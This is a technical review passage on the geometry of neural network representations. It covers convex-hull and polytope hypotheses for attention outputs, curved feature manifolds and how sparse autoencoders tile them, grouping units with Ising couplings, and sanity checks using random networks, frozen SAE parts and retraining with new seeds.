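A matrix maps a weighted average of points to the same weighted average of their images. Each attention head therefore contributes a point in the convex hull of its transformed values, and the sum of the heads' contributions lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls.

Fel and colleagues also prove that the outputs fill the whole sum, except its boundary, if every head can produce any set of positive weights. A head can do so if its scores $q \cdot k_j$ can take any values, since scores of $\log a_j$ give the weights $a_j$. The model they study does not meet this condition. Each image has 261 tokens, so a head would need 260 degrees of freedom, but its queries have only 64 dimensions. The outputs lie in the Minkowski sum without filling it.

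There are three more gaps between this result and the hypothesis. First, the value vectors depend on the image, so the corners of the hulls do too, whereas the hypothesis requires one set of archetypes for the whole layer. Second, the model adds the attention output to the token's previous vector, which need not lie in any of these hulls. Third, a nonlinear layer follows, which does not generally map hulls to hulls. *Settling* (2026) also makes this last point and warns against extending the property of a single head to complete transformers.

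### Two heads in the plane

Suppose the first head's matrix maps its two value vectors to $(0,0)$ and $(2,1)$, and the second head's matrix maps its three value vectors to $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The first hull is a segment and the second is a triangle.

Adding every corner of one hull to every corner of the other gives six points: $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(2,1)$, $(4,1)$ and $(2,3)$. The Minkowski sum is their convex hull, a pentagon with an area of 8. The point $(2,1)$ lies inside it, so it is not a corner even though both heads put all their weight on a single value there.

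If the first head's scores are 1.1 and 0 for its values in that order, its weights are 0.75 and 0.25 and it contributes $(0.5, 0.25)$. If the second head's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it contributes $(0.6, 0.4)$. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions, $(1.1, 0.65)$.

Other weights give the same output. The first head could put all its weight on $(0,0)$, while the second uses weights of 0.125, 0.55 and 0.325. Three free weights determine only two coordinates, so one cannot recover the weights from the output. The problem is similar in DINOv2, where 12 heads, each with 260 free weights, together produce a vector of 768 numbers.

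### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on patches of ImageNet photographs, using the last layer of DINOv2. They moved from one activation vector to another in a straight line and measured the distance to the nearest real activation vector along the way. The line soon left the data. They then linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and followed the shortest route through the links, which stayed close to the data. They interpret these routes as walks along the faces of the polytopes.

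The second half of this result is almost guaranteed, because the routes consist of short steps between real activation vectors. The first half is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex. Straight lines can leave the data only if the activation vectors form a union of different sums or occupy only a small part of one sum.

High dimension alone could also produce this result. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which contains no polytopes, the directions from the centre to two random points are almost perpendicular. The midpoint of the two points is therefore about 45 degrees from each and farther from nearly all the others, so its cosine distance to the nearest data point is about 0.29.

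The second test applied archetypal analysis to the patches of one image at a time. About ten archetypes were enough to match the SAE's reconstruction error, even though archetypal analysis has stricter constraints on its coefficients. But it also has a large advantage, because it fits new archetypes to each image while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images.

Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components fitted to the same image would always reconstruct its patches at least as accurately. The result therefore shows that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions. Comparing the two errors would show whether the patches also fill a polytope, in which case the convex constraint would add little error.

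In a third test, the researchers clustered the archetypes by how often they were active together, and the resulting table showed blocks along its diagonal. Sorting a table by cluster tends to produce such blocks, so this result needs to be compared with one from a shuffled table.

Fel and colleagues call these results "compatible evidence, not proof" and note that several mechanisms could produce the same patterns. The activations could lie on a curved surface. Straight lines between them would then leave the surface, routes between neighbours would follow it, and a few archetypes would approximate a small piece of it. The activations could also form separate clusters for sky, grass and dog. Straight lines would then cross the gaps between clusters, and archetypes near the clusters would reconstruct most patches. A handful of ordinary linear features with bounded strengths would also keep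 an image's patches in a low-dimensional polytope.

### Recovering the separate hulls

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not be possible to identify the hulls from the activation vectors. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions, which suggests two properties with three alternatives each. It is also the sum of three segments, which suggests three properties that each vary between two extremes. No sample of points from the hexagon, however large, is enough to tell which description is correct.

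Fel and colleagues prove that decompositions into sums of convex hulls are generally not unique. Their proof splits up the support function, which gives a set's farthest extent in each direction. The support function of a Minkowski sum is the sum of its parts' support functions. But Fel and colleagues overstate how freely the function can be split, because the resulting parts are not always support functions of convex sets. A triangle, for example, is a sum only of smaller triangles of the same shape and orientation (or single points). The amount of ambiguity therefore depends on the set's shape.

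They suggest using information from inside the network. The attention weights and value vectors show what each head contributed, so an analyst can compute an attention layer's separate hulls directly for a given image. Looking for hulls that stay the same across images would be a much stronger test of the hypothesis than any statistic of the summed vectors.

### Steering towards a point

If concepts are corners of convex hulls, steering should move the activation vector towards a particular point and stop there, whereas steering along a feature's direction has no natural stopping point. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering's effect often levels off or reverses at high strength, but they do not test it. The pattern is weak evidence for hulls, because later layers are nonlinear and could fail on very large inputs even if concepts are not corners of hulls.

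In the example with two heads, suppose we steer the output $(1.1, 0.65)$ towards the first head's second value by adding $t\,(2,1)$. At $t = 0.75$ that head's full weight is on this value, and the output is $(2.6, 1.4)$. The vector stays inside the pentagon until $t = 1.08$, but going beyond $t = 0.75$ requires the second head's weights to change as well. Too much steering can therefore alter an unrelated property before the vector leaves the set of possible outputs. An analyst who checks only whether the steered vector still resembles real data would miss this change.

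Fel and colleagues recommend tracking the weight on the target archetype and stopping when it no longer rises. This requires knowing the hull, which means solving the identification problem first.

### The Polytopal Neural Network

Wedenborg, Nørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The Polytopal Neural Network*, build a polytope into the network instead of searching for one afterwards. After a chosen layer, they replace each activation vector $z$ with the nearest point in a polytope with $K$ archetypes as corners:

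$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k a_k, \qquad s = \arg\min_s \Big\| z - \sum_k s_k a_k \Big\|^2, \qquad s_k \geq 0, \quad \sum_k s_k = 1.$$

The next layer receives only $r$, so the weights $s_k$ describe everything that passes through this point of the network.

Each archetype is a weighted average of the activation vectors of a small reference set, and each member of that set is a weighted average of training inputs. The network learns both sets of weights. Solving for $s$ exactly on every input is slow, so a small extra network predicts it. Wedenborg and colleagues train this predictor only to reduce the distance between $z$ and $r$, which prevents it from distorting the archetypes to improve the classification.

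| Task | Archetypes | Accuracy without polytope | Accuracy with polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 128 | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 25 | 94.6% | 91.7% |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 25 | 90.4% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10 | 94.47% | 94.46% |

The CIFAR-10 result is unsurprising, because ten archetypes allow one corner for each class. The ImageNet results are more informative because there are far fewer archetypes than classes. But 128 archetypes also restrict the vectors to 127 dimensions, and the comparison with an unrestricted network does not separate the effect of this restriction from the effect of convexity. For autoencoders, Wedenborg and colleagues also tested a flat subspace with the same number of components. It generally reconstructed images better than the polytope, so convexity itself worsens reconstruction, though less as the number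 of archetypes grows.

In the ImageNet models, a linear classifier follows the polytope, so each class score is an exact sum of contributions from the archetypes. If nonlinear layers follow, the weights describe the intermediate vector but not its effect on the output. To check this effect in a small image classifier, Wedenborg and colleagues removed the archetype with the largest weight and rescaled the others. This changed more predictions than removing a random archetype, but a random archetype usually has little weight. Removing archetypes of similar weight would better show whether their identity matters.

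Each constrained layer has a single polytope, not a sum of several, so the network's accuracy is little evidence of whether ordinary networks form Minkowski sums. However, the single polytope avoids the identification problem. The ImageNet vectors are projected to 256 dimensions, where 128 archetypes normally form a simplex, so the weights are unique.

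## Finding curved structures spread over many units

Unlike a polytope, a circle has no corners that a few units could represent. If a network's activation vectors for the months lie on a circle, as correlations in text suggest they would, an SAE has to reconstruct the circle from straight directions. It often uses many units, each active on one part of the circle. An analyst who inspects these units one at a time sees a dozen narrow detectors and misses the yearly cycle. To recover the cycle, the analyst has to work out which units belong together.

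### A circle covered by four units and by twelve

Suppose the points form a circle of radius 1 around the origin of a plane, the units' directions have length one and are evenly spaced around it, and the decoder bias is zero. Four non-negative units can reconstruct every point exactly, because two represent the positive and negative values of the horizontal coordinate and the other two do the same for the vertical coordinate. With twelve units, the result depends on how many the encoder allows to be active for each point.

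| Units | Encoder | Active units per point | Mean squared error | Mean sum of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ReLU, no bias | 2 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 4 | TopK, $K = 1$ | 1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 12 | ReLU, no bias | 6 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 12 | ReLU, each unit active within 30 degrees of its direction | 2 | 0.011 | 1.02 |
| 12 | TopK, $K = 1$ | 1 | 0.023 | 0.99 |

If only one unit may be active, going from four units to twelve cuts the error to an eighth. If two may be active, four units already give no error, but twelve give a lower L1 penalty. This is because reaching a point halfway between two directions takes more total activation when they are at right angles than when they are 30 degrees apart. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the total loss is 0.13 for the four-unit code and 0.11 for the code in the fourth row.

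Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both effects. Suppose a feature fills part of a sphere of radius $t$ in $d$ dimensions, and at most $k < d$ units may be active on it. The number of units needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ is then at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

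for some constant $C$. For a circle and one active unit, halving the error takes twice as many units. Their second theorem says that adding almost any further direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the L1 loss, even if the existing directions already span the subspace. It assumes an optimal code for each input and does not cover TopK.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports the same behaviour in training. ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 units covered a circle with arcs that got shorter as the number of units grew, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of units. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 units. An SAE could therefore use its units to represent one common curved feature rather than rare ones. In one simulation of this kind, an SAE with 100 million units found only three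 million features.

The same experiments provide the best argument against this happening in practice. When the points also varied in distance from the origin, between 0.5 and 2, adding units beyond about $2d$ stopped helping the SAEs. For a circle, $2d$ is four, which corresponds to the four-unit code. The table's fourth encoder shows why. Its thresholds suit vectors of length 1, so a vector of length 0.5 activates no units, while one of length 2 activates four or five and is reconstructed with a length of about 16. The four-unit code without a bias is exact at any length. This argument does not apply to TopK without biases, because the units it selects do not depend on the vector's length, and the experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU.

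The paper leaves open whether real SAEs neglect rare features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a curved feature with $n$ units is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, the harmful case arises when $\beta < \alpha$, meaning that the loss falls too slowly with added units relative to how fast the frequencies fall with rank. The paper infers an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from the frequencies of units in Gemma SAEs, which fall with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. But in its formula the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and the harmful case would not arise. However, tiling may distort these frequencies.

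Dense tiling should also give neighbouring decoder columns cosines near 1. In a Gemma SAE that the paper examined closely, the few units with cosines above 0.97 all had a dead unit as their nearest neighbour. This rules out only dense tiling, because a circle needs at least 26 units for neighbouring directions to have cosines above 0.97.

### Features with more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a multi-dimensional feature is more than a bundle of simpler ones. Rotate and shift the feature's coordinates in any way, then split them into two groups $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some choice makes it either

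- separable, meaning that $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or
- a mixture, meaning that some of the points lie in a lower-dimensional flat piece and the rest lie elsewhere, as when each dog breed has its own axis and only one breed is present at a time.

A circle with evenly spread points is irreducible because, however the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and no straight line meets the circle at more than two points. A simplex with points only at its corners is a mixture, so it is reducible, unlike the filled simplices that representations of beliefs can form.

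Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b), \qquad M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

$S$ is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, and $M_\varepsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow flat band. A high $S$ and a low $M_\varepsilon$ suggest an irreducible feature. Graded measures are necessary even for a perfect ring of weekdays. Its seven isolated points are strictly a mixture, since a line can pass through two of them.

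One method for finding these curved structures clusters the decoder columns of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), either by linking columns whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold or by spectral clustering. Each group is a candidate structure. The method then reconstructs activation vectors from that group alone and applies principal component analysis to the result. This method depends on tiling, because only a structure covered by many units has columns close enough to link.

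In GPT-2 small, the method found rings for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, it found rings for days and months. The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponds to intensity, and the ring widens along it, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. Among 1,000 GPT-2 clusters, days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a score that combined two measures. Combining them differently moved months down to 105th.

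### Changing the day on the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use these circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10 even though it also has the circles, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

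For the test, the researchers fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to each day's position on a unit circle. They then moved the activation vector to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried positions that no real prompt produces, including ones inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

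They repeated the test with the plane that SAE clustering had found in Mistral's layer 8. The average log-odds in favour of the new answer were 2.01, against 2.58 for the fitted circle. In layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave 2.32, while the circle fitted on layer 8 had almost no effect. The clustering had evidently found a plane that the model uses.

Engels and colleagues say they do not know why they found so few interpretable examples. Most multi-dimensional features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may miss some, or there may not be many.

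### Sums of curved structures

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* starts from a general model of such activations. Each activation vector is a sum of points from a few curved structures:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface, and lies in a flat subspace of $k_i$ dimensions. A circle has one degree of freedom but spans a plane, so its $k_i$ is 2. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. The sums of convex hulls proposed for DINOv2 have the same form, but with flat-sided pieces.

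An SAE captures a manifold if one fixed set of at most $k$ units can reconstruct all its points accurately. The paper's subspace-recovery theorem gives sufficient conditions. Some $k$ decoder columns must span exactly the manifold's subspace, the SAE's error on the manifold must be at most $\lambda$, and the dictionary must meet the older guarantee for sparse recovery, which limits its largest absolute inner product $\mu$. Solved for $\mu$, that guarantee reads

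$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Those $k$ units then reconstruct the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$. The last condition, called incoherence, prevents other columns from being used in place of the chosen ones. For a circle, the limit is 1/3, far below the 0.87 between neighbours in the twelve-unit code.

The theorem concerns an idealised decoder that finds each code by orthogonal matching pursuit, which allows negative coefficients. SAE codes cannot be negative, which matters for a circle around the origin. Two non-negative units reach only the wedge between their directions, so covering the circle takes at least three. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute inner product of at least 0.5, so no dictionary that covers the circle using directions in its plane can meet the theorem's condition. A circle displaced from the origin at right angles to its plane is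 easier to cover, because it can fit inside the cone of three perpendicular units if its radius is at most 0.71 times the displacement. Whether a non-negative code can capture the cones that Engels and colleagues describe therefore depends on how wide they are.

Where an SAE does not capture a manifold, the paper distinguishes two kinds of tiling.

| Regime | Units used | Units active together | Circle example |
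|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the subspace has dimensions | The same set everywhere | Four units, roughly |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few, different in each place | Twelve units, one active |
| Dilution | Many | Several, in overlapping sets that shift along the manifold | Twelve units, six active |

The four-unit code fits the first row only roughly, since opposite units are never active together.

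### From synthetic shapes to Llama

The researchers tested this on artificial data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each input was the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 units, of which 3 to 25 were active at a time. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they chose the few decoder columns that best spanned the manifold's subspace, kept only those units' values, and calculated how much of the manifold's variance the result explained.

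Capture was best with about four active units. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared units and were fragmented, and with more, each manifold was spread over redundant units. Four active units cannot reconstruct these inputs exactly, because four of the manifolds together span 10.5 dimensions on average. Capture peaks where a manifold's reconstruction is most concentrated in a few units, which need not be where the reconstruction is most accurate.

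Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 units. They collected activation vectors for concepts that vary continuously, including temperature, age, colour, day and year. In all the SAEs they analysed, explained variance kept growing as more units were counted, well past the number that capture would need, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime. Across the range of years, some units responded to the last digit, switching on every ten years, while others followed the decade. Goodfire's account of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, describes a unit labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the temperature curve, and a unit for extreme heat that is active at the other.

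Dalili and Mahdavi found something similar for the months in Mistral 7B. Of 77 SAE units that respond to month names, the twelve with the largest contributions account for only 28 per cent of the activation.

### Why similar directions are not enough

Clustering by cosine finds the twelve-unit circle because each direction has a cosine of 0.87 with the next, so the links form a closed chain. On the four-unit circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0 and opposites have a cosine of −1, so a graph that links similar directions splits into four pieces. The method of Engels and colleagues can therefore miss the structures that an SAE captures well. Patchy tiling, where units cover separate stretches with gaps between them, can also break the chain.

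The alternative is to group units by when they are active. Simple correlation has two weaknesses: two units can be correlated only because both depend on a third, and units that are active almost everywhere seem related to everything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* addresses both problems by fitting an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms each point up or down.

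1. **Binarise the code.** Run the SAE on many inputs and record $s_i = +1$ if unit $i$ is active and $-1$ if it is not.
2. **Fit the pairwise Ising model.** It gives each pattern a probability whose logarithm is a sum of terms for single units and for pairs:
$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$
The field $h_i$ accounts for how often unit $i$ is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures what units $i$ and $j$ reveal about each other once the states of all the others are known, and is zero if they reveal nothing. Computing the probabilities exactly would mean summing over every possible pattern, so the researchers maximise a pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each unit's state from the rest:
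$$P(s_i = +1 \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2\,(h_i + \sum_{j} J_{ij} s_j)\big)}.$$
A penalty pushes weak couplings towards zero.
3. **Group the units.** The Louvain algorithm, which looks for densely linked communities in a network, divides the units by $|J_{ij}|$. The absolute value matters because units that shatter a manifold exclude one another and so have strong negative couplings.
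4. **Check the dimension.** Apply principal component analysis to each group's codes, and keep the group if the variance drops sharply after a few components.
5. **Decode the group.** Look at the part of the activation space that its decoder columns span. For days and colours, projecting activation vectors onto this subspace showed the shape more faithfully than plotting the units' values.

The signs of the couplings also indicate the regime. They are mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

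On the artificial data, the couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active units, more than was best for capture. On a Llama SAE with 32,768 units, the procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning. It also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

There is less evidence that couplings beat other measures. The researchers compared five measures on only nine units, chosen with labels: the top three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one unit is active when another is) separated the three sets clearly, while decoder cosine and ordinary correlation did not. Conditional co-activation is a sensible first attempt because it takes much less computation than an Ising model, which has about 537 million couplings for 32,768 units.

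### Feature splitting

Several narrower units in a larger SAE often replace a broad unit in a smaller one, an effect called feature splitting. The narrower units may correspond to real subcategories, such as breeds of dog. But units that represent a circle can split even when the circle has no real subcategories. Going from four units to twelve replaces broad arcs with narrow ones, and the narrow arcs depend on where training happened to place the units' directions.

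*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* offers this as one reason why separately trained SAEs disagree about their units. It compared SAEs of different designs and found little agreement between their decoder columns but strong agreement between their codes for the points of a given manifold. The agreement between codes is less surprising than it sounds, because any two SAEs that reconstruct the same points well must preserve much of the same shape.

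Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view, that activations are built from a fixed stock of one-dimensional features, which SAEs recover in order of frequency as they grow. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-unit SAEs had a close match in every larger one. A unit for words beginning with "a" split as the SAEs grew, but a unit for the whole category returned at the largest sizes. The splitting disappeared when the smaller SAEs could activate as many units as the largest, so Peng and colleagues attribute it mainly to too tight a limit on active units.

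Peng and colleagues also show that one-dimensional features can produce curves. For 366 dates such as "March 5", they kept only the values of twelve month-related units in the largest SAE. The yearly cycle appeared in these values without any use of the units' directions. The values of eight colour units also traced a curve of colours. Tiling predicts such curves too, since twelve overlapping units around a year are a tiling. As SAEs grow, the number of month units should level off on the atomic view, while tiling could continue down to weeks and days. Twelve units were enough in an SAE of 131,072, which slightly favours the atomic view, but the researchers picked them by inspection, and narrower ones may exist.

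The two explanations of splitting also overlap. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a multi-dimensional feature needs a growing number of units only if too few units are allowed to be active at once.

### Steering a curve with one unit

Steering with a single unit adds a multiple of one straight direction. Suppose the activation vector is at 90 degrees on the circle and the goal is to move it to 0 degrees, where one unit's direction points. Adding that direction once brings the vector to 45 degrees and makes it 41 per cent longer. Adding more brings it closer to 0 degrees, but it never gets there and moves farther from the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that this is why steering with single units often works poorly.

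Experiments that steer a model along straight and curved paths support the view that these structures are curved. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moving activations from one day to another along a fitted curve shifted the model's answers through the days in order, while a straight path made them jump between days that are not adjacent. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering pushed a model's predicted distribution of numbers far from the intended one, while following the curve kept it closer. Neither paper's comparison steers with single SAE units, so the link between curvature and the weakness of those units remains an inference.

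### Units that belong to several structures

The researchers who proposed the Ising procedure call this kind of grouping a workaround rather than a solution. Their main worry is mixed selectivity, where one unit takes part in several structures. For example, a unit for numbers ending in seven could belong to the structures for years, ages and temperatures. Its couplings would link all three, and the Louvain algorithm, which puts each unit in one community, would either merge the structures or leave two of them incomplete. The researchers also note that the dilution regime, in which they found the Llama SAEs, does not produce well-defined communities. They acknowledge assuming that the curved shapes are manifolds in the strict sense.

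An independent test supports the concern about correlated concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, built artificial data from 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes and measured the fraction of each shape's variance that a method recovered. They grouped an SAE's units by partial correlation, which, like an Ising coupling, relates two units while holding the others fixed. This recovered 0.65 of the variance when the shapes occurred independently and 0.59 when they were correlated. A method that did not hold the other units fixed fell from 0.60 to 0.41. They also tried an Ising-style analysis on SAEs for real vision models, "without great success".

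Newer designs build the groups in from the start. The block-sparse featurizer of *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) replaces each unit with a small block of directions that switch on together. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's test, its recovery score was 0.77 both with and without correlations. Dalili and Mahdavi's version, trained on GPT-2, used one block of six directions to identify which member of a family, such as weekdays, was present. It was 86 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for the best ordinary SAE using up to six units. However, it reconstructed activations slightly less well, and a language model's descriptions of its blocks predicted their activity less accurately.

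Using blocks does not end the splitting, however. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that two blocks often shared one shape, even when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes. Both blocks started training on the same feature, then drifted towards perpendicular parts of it. A selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

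## Checking a geometric finding with baselines, repeated training and interventions

A triangle or ring found with an SAE may reflect how the network arranges its activation vectors, or the SAE may create the shape during training. High-dimensional space may also produce it from almost any input, which is why random word lists pass simplex tests and small samples are nearly always separable. Starting with the quickest checks makes sense, since counting active units takes minutes and repeated training can take days.

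### Units that never fire

Dead units receive no training signal, so their decoder columns show little about the network. Distinguishing them from rarely active units takes a large sample. A unit active on one token in a million has a 37 per cent chance of not activating over a million tokens, and about a 5 per cent chance over three million.

Dead units may also have a geometric cause. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the fact that an encoder trained with an L1 penalty tries to predict the best sparse code in one step. If many decoder columns are similar, a tiny change in the activation vector can change the best code completely. For an active set $A$ with columns $D_A$, the sensitivity grows with

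$$\frac{\|D_{A^c}^\top D_A\|}{\lambda_{\min}(D_A^\top D_A)}.$$

The numerator measures the overlap between active and inactive columns, and the denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the active columns' matrix of inner products. For two active columns with cosine $c$, this eigenvalue is $1-c$, so raising $c$ from 0 to 0.9 makes the bound ten times larger through the denominator alone. A one-step encoder cannot reproduce such a code. It may learn negative pre-activations for some units, and ReLU then passes no gradient that could make them active again.

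In the test, 1,024 true directions shared a 256-dimensional space, with 16 active at a time. When the directions were unrelated, every method worked reasonably well. When every pair had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, over 95 per cent of the units in TopK SAEs died, compared with about 41 per cent in the SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues propose, which adds a squared penalty and adjusts the L1 penalty for each unit. None of the SAEs had the extra loss term that normally revives dead units, so the 95 per cent figure overstates how many die in practice. The proposed mechanism also concerns the L1 penalty, which TopK SAEs do not use, so the test supports a link between similar directions and dead units more than it supports that mechanism.

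When units tile a ring, neighboring units have similar directions, and one may rarely activate because its neighbors activate in its place. A gap in the ring of units may therefore be caused by such a unit rather than by a gap in the data. Plotting the activation vectors themselves shows whether the data has a gap.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of them. The last column of the table applies their design to geometry.

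| Altered network | What it keeps from training | Likely source of a shape found there |
|---|---|---|
| All weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance | The scale of the weights | The text or the architecture |
| The same, but with the trained token embeddings | The vector for each token | The embeddings |
| The network before its first training step | Nothing | The text or the architecture |
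| The trained network, with a new random vector each time a token occurs | All later layers | The network's response to noise |

The TopK SAEs had 32 active units per input and 64 times as many units as dimensions, and were trained on 100 million tokens. Heap and colleagues scored 100 units per SAE by how well a language model's description of each unit predicted which tokens activated it. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while scores for the noise version were near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for the two.

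Part of the reason may be that random weights can preserve a sparse code. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum $x = Dz$, a random matrix $W$ turns it into $Wx = (WD)z$, which keeps the code $z$ and replaces the directions $D$ with $WD$. A random network also gives each token the same starting vector each time it appears. In one untrained model, a unit responded to the word "papers", so its behavior was easy to describe.

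Large random matrices roughly preserve angles, so a shape in the trained embeddings, such as a circle of months, could still be present after many random layers. Finding the circle in a late layer therefore doesn't show that any layer computed it.

Heap and colleagues rightly don't treat the result as conclusive evidence against SAEs. They found that the trained and randomised networks differed in token entropy, which measures how many different tokens activate a unit. Token entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, while most units in the randomised ones continued to activate on only one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

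Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where they repeated SAE training with different seeds on a trained and a random GPT-2. Many SAE units from the trained network reappeared in nearly every run. Few from the random network did, even though some of them still had high description scores. A geometric study should compare the score for the shape itself between trained and randomised networks, then check whether the shape recurs across seeds in each.

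### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE rather than the network. They froze either the encoder vectors or the decoder columns at random values and trained the rest. In a less strict version, each decoder column could change as long as it kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

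On Gemma-2-2B, the soft version came close to ordinary SAEs. It explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for a fully trained JumpReLU SAE, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a BatchTopK SAE (a TopK variant that sets the number of active units per batch). But a cosine of 0.8 allows a column to turn by 37 degrees, with 36 per cent of its squared length outside its original direction, so these dictionaries are far from random. The strictly frozen versions explained only about 60 per cent of the variance and were worse at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. They came close to ordinary SAEs mainly on tests of whether a single unit could detect a known property of the text.

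A frozen decoder is a useful baseline for geometry because its columns contain no information about the network. Methods that group units by when they are active still run on it. If they find an equally clear triangle there, the triangle can't be attributed to the learned directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also showed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct directions. They generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. This setting is hard because, even with the true dictionary, L1 minimisation recovers most active sets only when they contain about 16 features or fewer. When all features were equally common, TopK still found 99.9 per cent of the directions. The other three designs found almost none, though they explained about 70 per cent of the variance. When frequencies were unequal, TopK found 43 per cent and the others found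 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones. A triangle with one rare corner could therefore look like a line segment in an SAE's dictionary.

### Training again with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They paired the 32,768 units of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder columns. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

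Two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their units, and about 35 per cent of units appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30 per cent. Overlap fell with more units or more active units and rose with longer training. If each corner of a triangle reappeared independently with a probability of 0.42, all three would reappear in 7 per cent of new SAEs. A test that required the same three units to reappear would therefore reject almost every triangle, including real ones.

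Short training makes this worse. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of units had a strict match, rising to 29 per cent after 50 million tokens. A flat reconstruction curve therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has trained long enough to be compared across seeds.

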